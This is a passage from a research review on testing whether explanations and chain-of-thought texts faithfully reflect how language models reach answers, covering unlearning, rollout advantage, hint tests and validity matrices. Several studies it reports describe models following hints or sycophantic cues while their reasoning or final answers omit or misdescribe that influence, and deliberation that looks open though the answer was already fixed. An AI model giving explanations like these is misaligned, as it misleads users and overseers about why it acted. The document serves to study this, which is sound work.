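Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, came closer to an ordinary rating study. They object to deletion because the model can often supply the missing fact again from what it learned in training. They therefore retrained the model briefly so that it became less likely to produce the content of one step. They checked that it still answered most other questions as before. The effect of step i was

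p(y | original model) − p(y | model after unlearning step i),

where y is the answer that the original model gave. Both models answered directly, without writing any reasoning, so a large drop suggests that the model had relied on that knowledge internally.

Participants saw 100 examples, each with a question, its answer options, the reasoning text and the model's answer. They rated how much one highlighted step supported the answer, from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the measured effects. The correlation rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues left out steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

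Unreliable ratings may have lowered these figures. With a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.54 would appear as 0.27. The question also encouraged people to judge the argument. A step can support an answer well even when the model could have reached that answer in several other ways, and unlearning the step would then change little. The low correlation is good evidence that support for an answer is a poor guide to what the model used, but weaker evidence about what people would say if asked directly which steps the model had used.

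### Importance as a change in probability

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids relying on a single deterministic continuation. It defines the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much an action improves the expected result. Let s be the problem together with the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model has written a. The advantage is then

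A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point, sampling each token from the model's predicted distribution. They counted how many of these continuations, called rollouts, ended in the original answer. If 26 of the 50 rollouts from before a step ended in that answer, and 47 of the 50 from after it, the step's advantage would be 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

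A response to a competition geometry problem contained a step with about that advantage. The model first wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Much later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, where it found a wrong sign. Its chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to about 94%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* claims that readers cannot tell from the text alone which self-check mattered more. That is slightly too strong, since only the later one names a specific place to look, although reasoning texts contain many specific suspicions that lead nowhere.

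Fifty rollouts give only a rough estimate of the probability, so comparing two neighbouring points would reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. The researchers therefore assumed that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, which let them pool the rollouts from many neighbouring points. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1 and could trace the jump to that step alone. When they selected steps using half of the rollouts, 97% to 99% of those steps passed the same test on the other half. The figure was 10% to 36% for a simpler method that compared each step only with its neighbour.

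In the main results, only about 2% of steps were consequential by this standard. These results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that wrote ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems with its longer "thinking" mode turned off. Consequential steps were more common in hard competition problems than in school arithmetic, where the model's answer was often certain before it started writing.

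The same measurement can show that a whole text made little difference. The researchers gave the model, now in thinking mode, 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. One version of the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. Without this hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, although the texts were nearly as long, averaging 16 steps instead of 19. In one published example, the model went back and forth over the poster's behaviour at length, which a reader would take for weighing up a decision. But the hint had already settled the decision, and the model's probability of ending on the expert's answer stayed close to 100% throughout.

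### Whether judges can find the consequential steps

The researchers then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading. Four judges, the largest with 32 billion parameters, saw the problem, the correct answer, the full response and the single step they were rating. The prompt explained advantage and asked them to estimate it between −1 and 1. The researchers also trained four "critics", built from the same models, on the measured probabilities for most of the responses and tested them on the rest.

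The main score, PR-AUC, measures how well a ranking puts the few consequential steps ahead of the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02 here, and a perfect one 1. The labels are estimates, so the researchers also calculated a noise ceiling by testing how well advantages estimated from half of the rollouts recovered labels based on the other half.

| Reader | Responses | PR-AUC | Noise ceiling |
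|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but the best scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Judges of every size scored at chance when the researchers instead asked for the probability after each step and calculated the differences themselves.

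Training helped most with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest in those responses, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In responses with right answers, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%. On a separate set of problems, at least one critic exceeded the ceiling for wrong answers, so the ceiling is better used as a benchmark than as a strict limit.

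The critics may have found wrong answers easier because, with thinking mode off, the model often produced a wrong answer suddenly at the end, so a critic could succeed simply by flagging the line that stated it. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the idea that solves a problem. The difference also depends on how importance is defined. When the researchers measured how much each step raised the probability of a correct answer, the critics did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones, relative to chance.

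Making the critics larger barely improved their scores, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps were consequential, although a better training method or more examples might extract more. The text does contain some of this information, since every critic did better than chance. The same pattern appeared when a larger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the responses. With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, the critics scored between 0.037 and 0.066, compared with about 0.005 for chance and a ceiling of about 0.3.

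Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar result by removing reasoning steps. They shortened correct mathematical reasoning texts as much as possible while the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the texts and classified steps as removable or not, with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity were at least 80% accurate.

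That comparison favours the classifiers, because they learned from examples and Gemini did not. Classifiers trained on the text alone scored in between, so part of Gemini's difficulty came from not having been trained on examples. In another test, Nikankin and colleagues used Gemini to decide which steps to try removing first, and were left with longer texts than when they tried steps in random order, for all five models on both sets of problems. A ranking based on the model's internal activity left shorter texts than random order in nine of the ten cases.

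All of these readers are language models, so the results do not show how well people would do. People might notice things that the judges missed, though the narrative test gives little reason to expect it. A more important difference is that the critics were trained on thousands of steps whose effects the researchers had measured, whereas people who rate explanations almost never find out whether they were right.

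Both the critics and the participants in the narrative test had to find single influential steps, but influence can also be spread across a text. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied more and more of it into a prompt that had no hint, and had the model continue. The model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer. There was usually no sudden jump at any one sentence, so a reader could not have identified a single sentence that introduced the bias. The hint also made some sentences less likely to appear. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, was 30% rarer in texts written with a hint.

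### When removal and advantage disagree

A step can be necessary for an answer and still have an advantage of zero. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* illustrates this with a model that evaluates Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values. Take the expression

not (True and False).

The model writes "True and False is False" and then concludes that the whole expression is True. Suppose it always solves such problems correctly, whether it starts from the beginning or from after that step. Then V = 1 and Q = 1, so the step's advantage is 0. But if the model had written "True and False is True", it would probably have given the wrong answer.

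Removal gives different verdicts on the same step, depending on what the model does next:

| Test of "True and False is False" | Likely result | Does the step matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare rollouts from before and after the step | Right answer every time | No |
| Delete it and compare the next sentence | The model writes the missing step | Yes |
| Delete it and let the model finish | The model works it out again and answers correctly | No |
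| Delete it and demand an answer at once | Wrong, if the model needs to write the step down | Yes |
| Replace it with a different result | Wrong answer | Yes |

The narrative test used the procedure in the second row, and Nikankin and colleagues used one close to the fourth.

The disagreement follows from the definition of advantage. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a at this point, and let Q′ be its average chance of reaching the answer if it writes something else. Its chance before the step is a weighted average,

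V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′,

and subtracting this from Q gives

A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′).

Advantage is therefore the benefit of writing this step instead of another, multiplied by the probability that the model would have written another. Suppose the model writes the correct Boolean step 98% of the time and then always succeeds, but succeeds only 20% of the time after writing anything else. The correct step raises the probability of success by 0.8 compared with the alternatives, but its advantage is only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, far below the 0.1 threshold for a consequential step.

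The opposite can happen too. The remark that led the model to the wrong sign in the geometry problem had a large advantage, but deleting it might well leave the answer unchanged once the corrected coordinate appears in later steps.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of measure also changes which kinds of sentence seem important. When they interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed its answers most. When they let it continue reasoning, plans and second thoughts had more influence than calculations. A plan often determines which calculations follow, so the calculations themselves may change little.

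Researchers who test readers against a causal measure therefore need to ask about the kind of influence they measured. If asked which step matters in the Boolean example, most people would probably choose "True and False is False", because the answer depends on it. They would be right about that dependence, but their choice would count as wrong in a study that used advantage as its criterion.

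## Checking faithfulness scores against each other and against plausibility

Causal measures can disagree about the same step, so a correlation between ratings and one such measure is hard to interpret. A low correlation might mean that the raters were wrong, the measure was poor, or the two measured different kinds of influence. Psychologists handle this problem by comparing a set of correlations. A score has convergent validity if it correlates well with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with measures of different constructs.

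### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. They reasoned that every score depends on both the construct and the method. For example, scores on an honesty questionnaire also depend on how people tend to answer questionnaires.

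Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between measurements made by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements made by methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two raters who read the same printout is close to the reliability end. Agreement between a rater and an LLM judge that reads the same printout is only a little closer to validity, whereas an intervention on the model is a very different method from either.

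The invented matrix below covers faithfulness and plausibility, each measured by human ratings and by a second method. For faithfulness, the second method is an intervention. For plausibility, it is the overlap between the explanation and the reasons other people wrote down before they saw it. In this example, faithfulness and plausibility themselves correlate at 0.2, the raters have enough evidence to judge the mechanism, and a shared liking for polished prose affects their ratings of both faithfulness and plausibility.

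| | Faithfulness, rated | Plausibility, rated | Faithfulness, intervention | Plausibility, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, rated | (0.80) | | | |
| Plausibility, rated | 0.29 | (0.80) | | |
| Faithfulness, intervention | 0.72 | 0.14 | (0.81) | |
| Plausibility, overlap | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.16 | (0.81) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the rest:

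- Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate substantially. Both of these correlations are 0.72.
- They should correlate more highly than measures that share neither construct nor method, which here correlate at 0.14 or 0.16.
- They should also correlate more highly than measures of different constructs by the same method. Only the two rated scales share a method here, and they correlate at 0.29.
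- The constructs should show the same pattern of relations whichever methods the researcher uses. Testing this properly takes a third construct, such as clarity, because two constructs have only one relation between them.

Now suppose the raters see only the printout and judge plausibility under both headings. Only the three correlations with rated faithfulness change:

| Rated faithfulness correlated with | Raters judge faithfulness | Raters judge plausibility |
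|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, intervention | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Plausibility, rated | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Plausibility, overlap | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The reliability of rated faithfulness is still 0.80, but the ratings of faithfulness and plausibility now correlate with each other as highly as either would with a repeat of itself. Both scales are measuring plausibility, because rated faithfulness correlates with the overlap score and not with the intervention results.

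A high correlation between rated faithfulness and rated plausibility is not enough to reject the two scales, because in some samples the faithful explanations really are the convincing ones. The researcher can check for this by correlating the second measures of faithfulness and plausibility. If that correlation were 0.7 instead of 0.16, the researcher would need a different sample, with more explanations that are true but strange, like "applied after 11 p.m.", and more that are familiar but false.

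Campbell and Fiske found the bad pattern in data that Kelley and Krey had published in 1934. Students rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings were reliable (0.74 to 0.89), but ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The test's low reliability (0.28 to 0.42) partly explains these weak correlations. But the usual correction, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises them only to 0.18 to 0.28.

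Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) review known weaknesses of the original requirements in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, the requirements have no significance tests, and it is often unclear what counts as a method. Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring each combination of construct and method with several questions, using a statistical model to remove the measurement error, and testing each requirement formally. A study cannot follow this advice if it measures faithfulness with one five-point question.

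### An early application to AI explanations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, built such a matrix for "concepts", which are patterns in a language model's internal activity. One concept in the study responded to words for compass directions. If h is the model's internal state and v is the direction in that state that represents the concept, the researchers can remove the concept by computing

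h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

They then measure how much the model's output changes. Other versions of the measure push the state slightly towards the concept instead, or compare outputs in a different way. To measure readability, Li and colleagues automatically scored how similar in meaning the words linked to a concept were. They also asked three people to rate, from 1 to 5, how readable each concept was on the input side (the words that activate it) and on the output side (the words it makes more likely).

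The raters agreed well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. This coefficient is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.77 would mean the same order for about 88% of pairs. The faithfulness measures had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another, and correlations between 0.0 and 0.3 with the readability measures. This is roughly the pattern that Campbell and Fiske wanted, and Li and colleagues concluded that the two sets of measures capture distinct properties.

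The design only partly supports that conclusion. Every faithfulness measure disturbs the model's internal state, and every readability measure in the matrix compares the meanings of words. The low correlations between the two families could therefore come from the difference in construct or the difference in method. There are also signs of method variance among the faithfulness measures, which agreed more when they disturbed the state or compared outputs in the same way.

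The readability scores have better evidence of convergence, since the best automatic score for input readability correlated at 0.56 with people's ratings. But the automatic scores for input and output readability correlated with each other at less than 0.15, so "readability" seems to cover two properties.

No one rated faithfulness in this study, so the matrix has no entry for human faithfulness ratings, the measure most in doubt. The study's faithfulness measures capture how much a concept affects the output and ignore the label that a person or a language model gives it. A concept that responds to compass directions would get the same score if someone labelled it "legal terms". The main results came from Pythia-70M, a very small model, though the researchers found similar patterns in GPT-2.

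### Questionnaires with several scales

When people rate explanations on several scales at once, the scales can be nearly interchangeable. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short text written by a language model. Participants said which was better, and by how much, on six scales. Their answers to the questions within each scale were consistent, with Cronbach's α between 0.71 and 0.88.

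Five of the scales (satisfaction, trust, understandability, decision support and persuasiveness) correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.99. By a common rule, two scales are distinct only if their correlation is lower than the square root of the average share of variance that each scale explains in its own questions. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, above their limits of 0.87 and 0.84. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect. They kept the scales separate in their analysis but advised caution about differences between them.

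The sixth scale, mental effort, correlated with the others at only 0.21 to 0.35. It may measure something different, but the low correlations could also be partly due to participants who tended to choose the same end of every scale, because the researchers reverse-scored this one. Since all six scales came from one questionnaire, the study cannot separate halo effects from real overlap between the qualities.

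Naveed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, but their participants would probably have rated the written explanations as more faithful than the highlights, even though the highlights were more closely connected to the classifier. The researchers based the written explanations on interviews with ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and told the language model to produce a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The highlights came from a method that traces a classifier's output back to individual words. Participants preferred the written explanations on all six scales, and one praised them for giving an in-depth account of the decision.

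In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a thesis on hate-speech detection, eight people rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness for 100 posts under four conditions, producing 9,600 ratings. One condition showed only the classifier's label. The other three added an explanation, which GPT wrote without information from the classifier, with the classifier's label, or with the label and scores for how much each word had contributed to it. The explanations scored higher than the label alone on all three scales, by about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. Trust barely depended on whether the classifier was right, averaging 96% to 98% as high for wrong decisions as for right ones.

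Rated faithfulness had almost no correlation with "ground-truth faithfulness" (below 0.03), and Aziz concludes that participants could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. However, this ground truth consisted of words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. The marked words show what people thought the classifier should have relied on, so they are a second measure of plausibility and not evidence of how the classifier worked.

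If the participants had rated plausibility instead of faithfulness, their scores should have correlated with the marked words. The near-zero correlation does not fit that explanation, but it also does not show that they judged the mechanism. They may have responded to fluency, which the marked words do not capture.

Adding the word-contribution scores raised rated faithfulness by about 0.17 points out of 5. Participants might have recognised better evidence, or just been impressed by technical detail. Testing a version with randomly shuffled scores would distinguish between these possibilities.

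### A positive correlation across models

One study found that plausible explanations do tend to be more faithful. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, measured faithfulness by activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question and record its internal states.
2. Run it on an altered question that has a different answer.
3. Copy one recorded state into the second run and measure how much of the original answer's probability returns.
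4. Repeat this for every layer and word position, which gives a map of the states that matter for the answer.
5. Make a second map in the same way for the model's written explanation.

The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each explanation. On both question sets that Yeo and colleagues examined, models with more plausible explanations also had higher patching scores.

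Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the comparison involved only six models. Models tuned to follow instructions scored high on both measures, so the tuning may have improved each separately. A correlation across models also may not hold among explanations from the same model. For example, one model's explanations could average 2 for plausibility and 0.2 for faithfulness, and another's 4 and 0.4, with the two qualities unrelated within each model. Plausibility would then help someone choose between the models but not decide which of one model's explanations to believe.

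The plausibility score also mixed plausibility with faithfulness. One of its six statements was that the explanation was accurate, and GPT-4o had to disagree if the explanation failed to reflect the model's decision-making. GPT-4o had no evidence about the model's decision-making, but the statement still blurs a distinction that the study set out to examine.

The patching score has a different limitation: it depends on which states produce the explanation rather than on what the explanation means. The explanations "income too low" and "income too high" might therefore get similar scores if both draw on the income figure in the same way.

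Other faithfulness tests ranked the same models differently. CC-SHAP also compares the basis of the answer with the basis of the explanation, but it uses the estimated importance of input words instead of internal states. Both CC-SHAP and patching scores run from −100 to 100. On common-sense questions, the smallest and largest untuned models both scored 82 on CC-SHAP, but on patching the smallest scored −6 and the largest scored 39. Yeo and colleagues argue that CC-SHAP is less trustworthy because it tests models on unnatural inputs. They may be right, but a rating study that used CC-SHAP as its criterion could reach a different conclusion from one that used patching.

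### Hint tests

Hint tests are a popular alternative because the intervention is simple. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran them on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers again after the researcher adds a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the researcher counts it as influenced by the hint.
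4. A classifier decides whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the text acknowledges the hint. Step 3 can count changes that the hint did not cause, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer. For hints that the model had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, 650 of 5,976 runs (11%) counted as influenced. If an irrelevant sentence would have moved 2% of answers to the same option, the hint would have had nothing to do with nearly a fifth of those 650 cases. In those cases, a text that left out the hint would be accurate but count as unfaithful. Running each question with an irrelevant sentence would show how common this is.

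Step 4 causes more trouble. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The second was a pipeline that accepted any text matching a pattern and had three language models vote on the rest. Its rate was 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every text and gave 69.7%. The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depended heavily on the hint:

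| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose the answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags contain the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took the answer from a private key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(The paper's pattern-matching rates for the five hints average about 82%, which does not fit its overall figure of 74.4%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent.)

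The professor's hint tests for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what someone else seems to believe. For this hint, κ between the pipeline and Sonnet was only 0.06. They disagreed on 885 texts, and in 883 of those the pipeline accepted the text and Sonnet did not. Young attributes the gap to different definitions. Pattern matching detects whether a text mentions the hint, while Sonnet judges whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer. The pipeline's language models had instructions like Sonnet's, but they were given only texts that the pattern search had not accepted.

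Young gives the example of a text that mentions the professor's hint that the answer is B, but presents careful analysis of the chemistry as the reason for choosing it. Young considers both verdicts defensible. Sonnet's stricter verdict seems better for judging faithfulness to the mechanism, because the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the text probably misreports why the model chose B. The looser definition would still suit someone who only wants to know whether the text reveals that a hint was present.

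The choice of classifier also affects which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline's rate was 94.8% and Sonnet's was 74.8%, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. The classifier is probably not the only cause of the gap between Young's results and Chen's, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies.

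Researchers must also decide which text counts as the explanation, because people who rated only the final answers would be judging a very different text from the reasoning. In a cruder keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

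In a hint test, the intervention gives good evidence that the hint changed the answer, but a reader or classifier still has to judge how the explanation describes the hint's role. The test is also narrow, because an explanation can mention the hint's influence and misdescribe everything else that led to the answer.

### Criteria that pick different winners

Measures can disagree even when no person reads the explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for three common tests of explanations that score or select parts of the input. Their example is an abstract model with four inputs, which could be the income, postcode, debts and job history on a loan form. The model gives refusing the loan a score of 20. Replacing one input with a neutral value lowers the score by 12 for income, 3 for postcode,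 2 for debts and 1 for job history.

Each of three explanations gives every input an importance score, and its two highest-scoring inputs serve as the reasons for the refusal:

| Importance scores | Reasons given | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, postcode | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Postcode, debts | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
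| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Debts, job history | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance scores and the measured effects of changing one input at a time, so the first explanation gets a perfect score. Sufficiency is how far the refusal score falls when only the two stated reasons remain, and the second explanation does best. Comprehensiveness is how far the refusal score falls when the two stated reasons are removed, and the third explanation does best. The results differ because the inputs interact. Removing the debts lowers the refusal score by 2 points and removing the job history lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

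Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of such disagreement: people might have different concepts of faithfulness, share a concept but apply it to different claims, or measure the same claim with different errors. After analysing eight criteria, they conclude that the second source explains most of it. An explanation that lists income and postcode can be read as a claim about whether the refusal depended on them, whether they were enough to produce it, or how much each contributed, and each criterion assumes one of these readings.

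This diagnosis fits the example, since all three criteria are exact calculations with no measurement error. But it may understate disagreement about the concept. Shanklin and colleagues consider only criteria that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Two models could give identical outputs on every input and still compute them differently, and none of the eight criteria would distinguish them. Yeo and colleagues define faithfulness as truth to the internal computation, so they disagree with Shanklin and colleagues about the concept as well as about which claim to test.

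Shanklin and colleagues choose among criteria by looking at what the explanation is for. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by taking the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score and dividing it among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the refusal score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either stated reason would.

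The procedure makes sense if a principal reason is one that contributed heavily to the refusal. It is less useful to applicants who want to find an error in their records or improve their chances. Testing each factor separately would not always work, though. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the test would suggest that neither contributed.

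### Choosing a criterion for a rating study

A researcher who wants to check ratings against an intervention should therefore start with the claim that users will take from the explanation. For an applicant who reads "income too low", the claim might be that a higher income would have led to approval. A regulator may want to know whether the postcode played any part, and testing this means changing the postcode both alone and together with other inputs. The researcher should ask raters about the same claim. The researcher should also choose the criterion before collecting ratings, because if several are available, one may well agree with the ratings by chance.

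Even a high correlation with one measure says little about another. If ratings correlate at r with the first measure, and the two measures correlate at m, the ratings' correlation with the second measure can lie anywhere between

rm − √((1 − r²)(1 − m²)) and rm + √((1 − r²)(1 − m²)).

With r = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the range is from −0.12 to 0.92. The study therefore needs at least two measures of its chosen claim, and their methods should overlap as little as possible. Young likewise recommends using at least two classifiers in hint tests and reporting the range of results.

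Researchers should report the ratings' correlation with each faithfulness measure and with an independent measure of plausibility. If the ratings correlate at 0.45 and 0.40 with two intervention-based measures and at 0.15 with plausibility, they have reasonable support, and the choice between the interventions hardly matters. If the correlations were 0.45, 0.05 and 0.60, a paper that reported only the first would be misleading, because the ratings correlate more strongly with plausibility than with either intervention-based measure.

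Averaging the results of the two interventions would hide a disagreement between them. If the interventions test different claims, both results may be right, and the researcher can say which claim the ratings support. If they test the same claim, at least one result is inaccurate, and trying both interventions on a model whose mechanism the researcher already knows can help show which.

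## Ratings of models whose mechanism is known

Researchers can build, train or edit a model so that they know how it decides. They then show people explanations that match this mechanism and explanations that do not, and check whether people rate the matching ones higher. The known mechanism is the criterion for faithfulness, so the test is only as reliable as the researchers' control over the model.

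### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. To check that the network used the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag only if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the pre-puberty group. For a network to count as "normal", the equivalent share had to be below 10% for every shortcut they tested.

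The check is necessary because a network may make little use of a planted feature. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of block animal by the position of their legs, and also linked the animals' colour and block shape to the answer. They then changed one feature at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9%, and the background, which had no link to the answer, 2.6%. Unlike the background, shape shifted the network's score in a fairly consistent direction, so "the network used the shape" is true, but only marginally. Before researchers can mark a rating wrong, they have to decide how much influence a feature must have for an explanation that cites it to count as true.

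The tag test verifies the shortcut when the tag is present, but it doesn't show how the network judges an X-ray without one. A rating study should therefore use tagged X-rays and include the normal network for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted the tag even for normal networks, which hardly used it. Such a heatmap is wrong for the normal network, although it would be right for the network that relies on the tag.

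In the same study, 200 people saw the output of dog-breed classifiers and said how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives median scores:

| Explanation | No warning: normal | No warning: shortcut | Warning: normal | Warning: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
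| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the shortcut models, and that with a warning only the concept scores did. Still, the heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median by a point, so people did not ignore them entirely. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods can reveal shortcuts the user does not know about.

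People's recommendations of a model are also a poor substitute for faithfulness ratings. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. They therefore asked 240 participants which features were relevant to the network, a question with a right answer. Neither of the two explanation methods they tested did better overall than a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes another option, which is to show people two similarly accurate models, only one of which has a planted fault, and count how often they choose the sound one.

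Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have asked people to rate explanations of planted mechanisms. Two come close, but they measured trust, satisfaction and understanding instead of rated faithfulness. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model whose only rule was that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct but didn't reveal the rule, and the charts implied that the model used every feature.

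The group that saw everything was more satisfied with the explanation than the others (34.2 versus 26.4 on the study's scale) and agreed with the model more often (82.6% versus 69.5%). Nobody identified the full rule, and only three people identified part of it. The rule was the same for everyone, so the difference in satisfaction came entirely from the display.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested 818 non-experts on displays that explained biased loan models. They asked questions with correct answers, such as which feature had the most predictive power for a decision. The better people understood the models, the less they trusted them, largely because they noticed the bias. If the displays had been scored by trust, the clearest ones would have tended to score lower.

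### Training a model to follow set weights

Shortcuts suit explanations that name a single cause. For explanations that say how much each factor counted, researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further, to make choices with weights they have set. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each chose between options that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
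2. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher weighted total.
3. They fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per decision-maker, without ever showing it the weights.
4. They had the model make 50 new choices per decision-maker and estimated from these the weights it was actually using.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

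| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Set weights with estimated weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights with the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Estimated weights with reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated weights with reports after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

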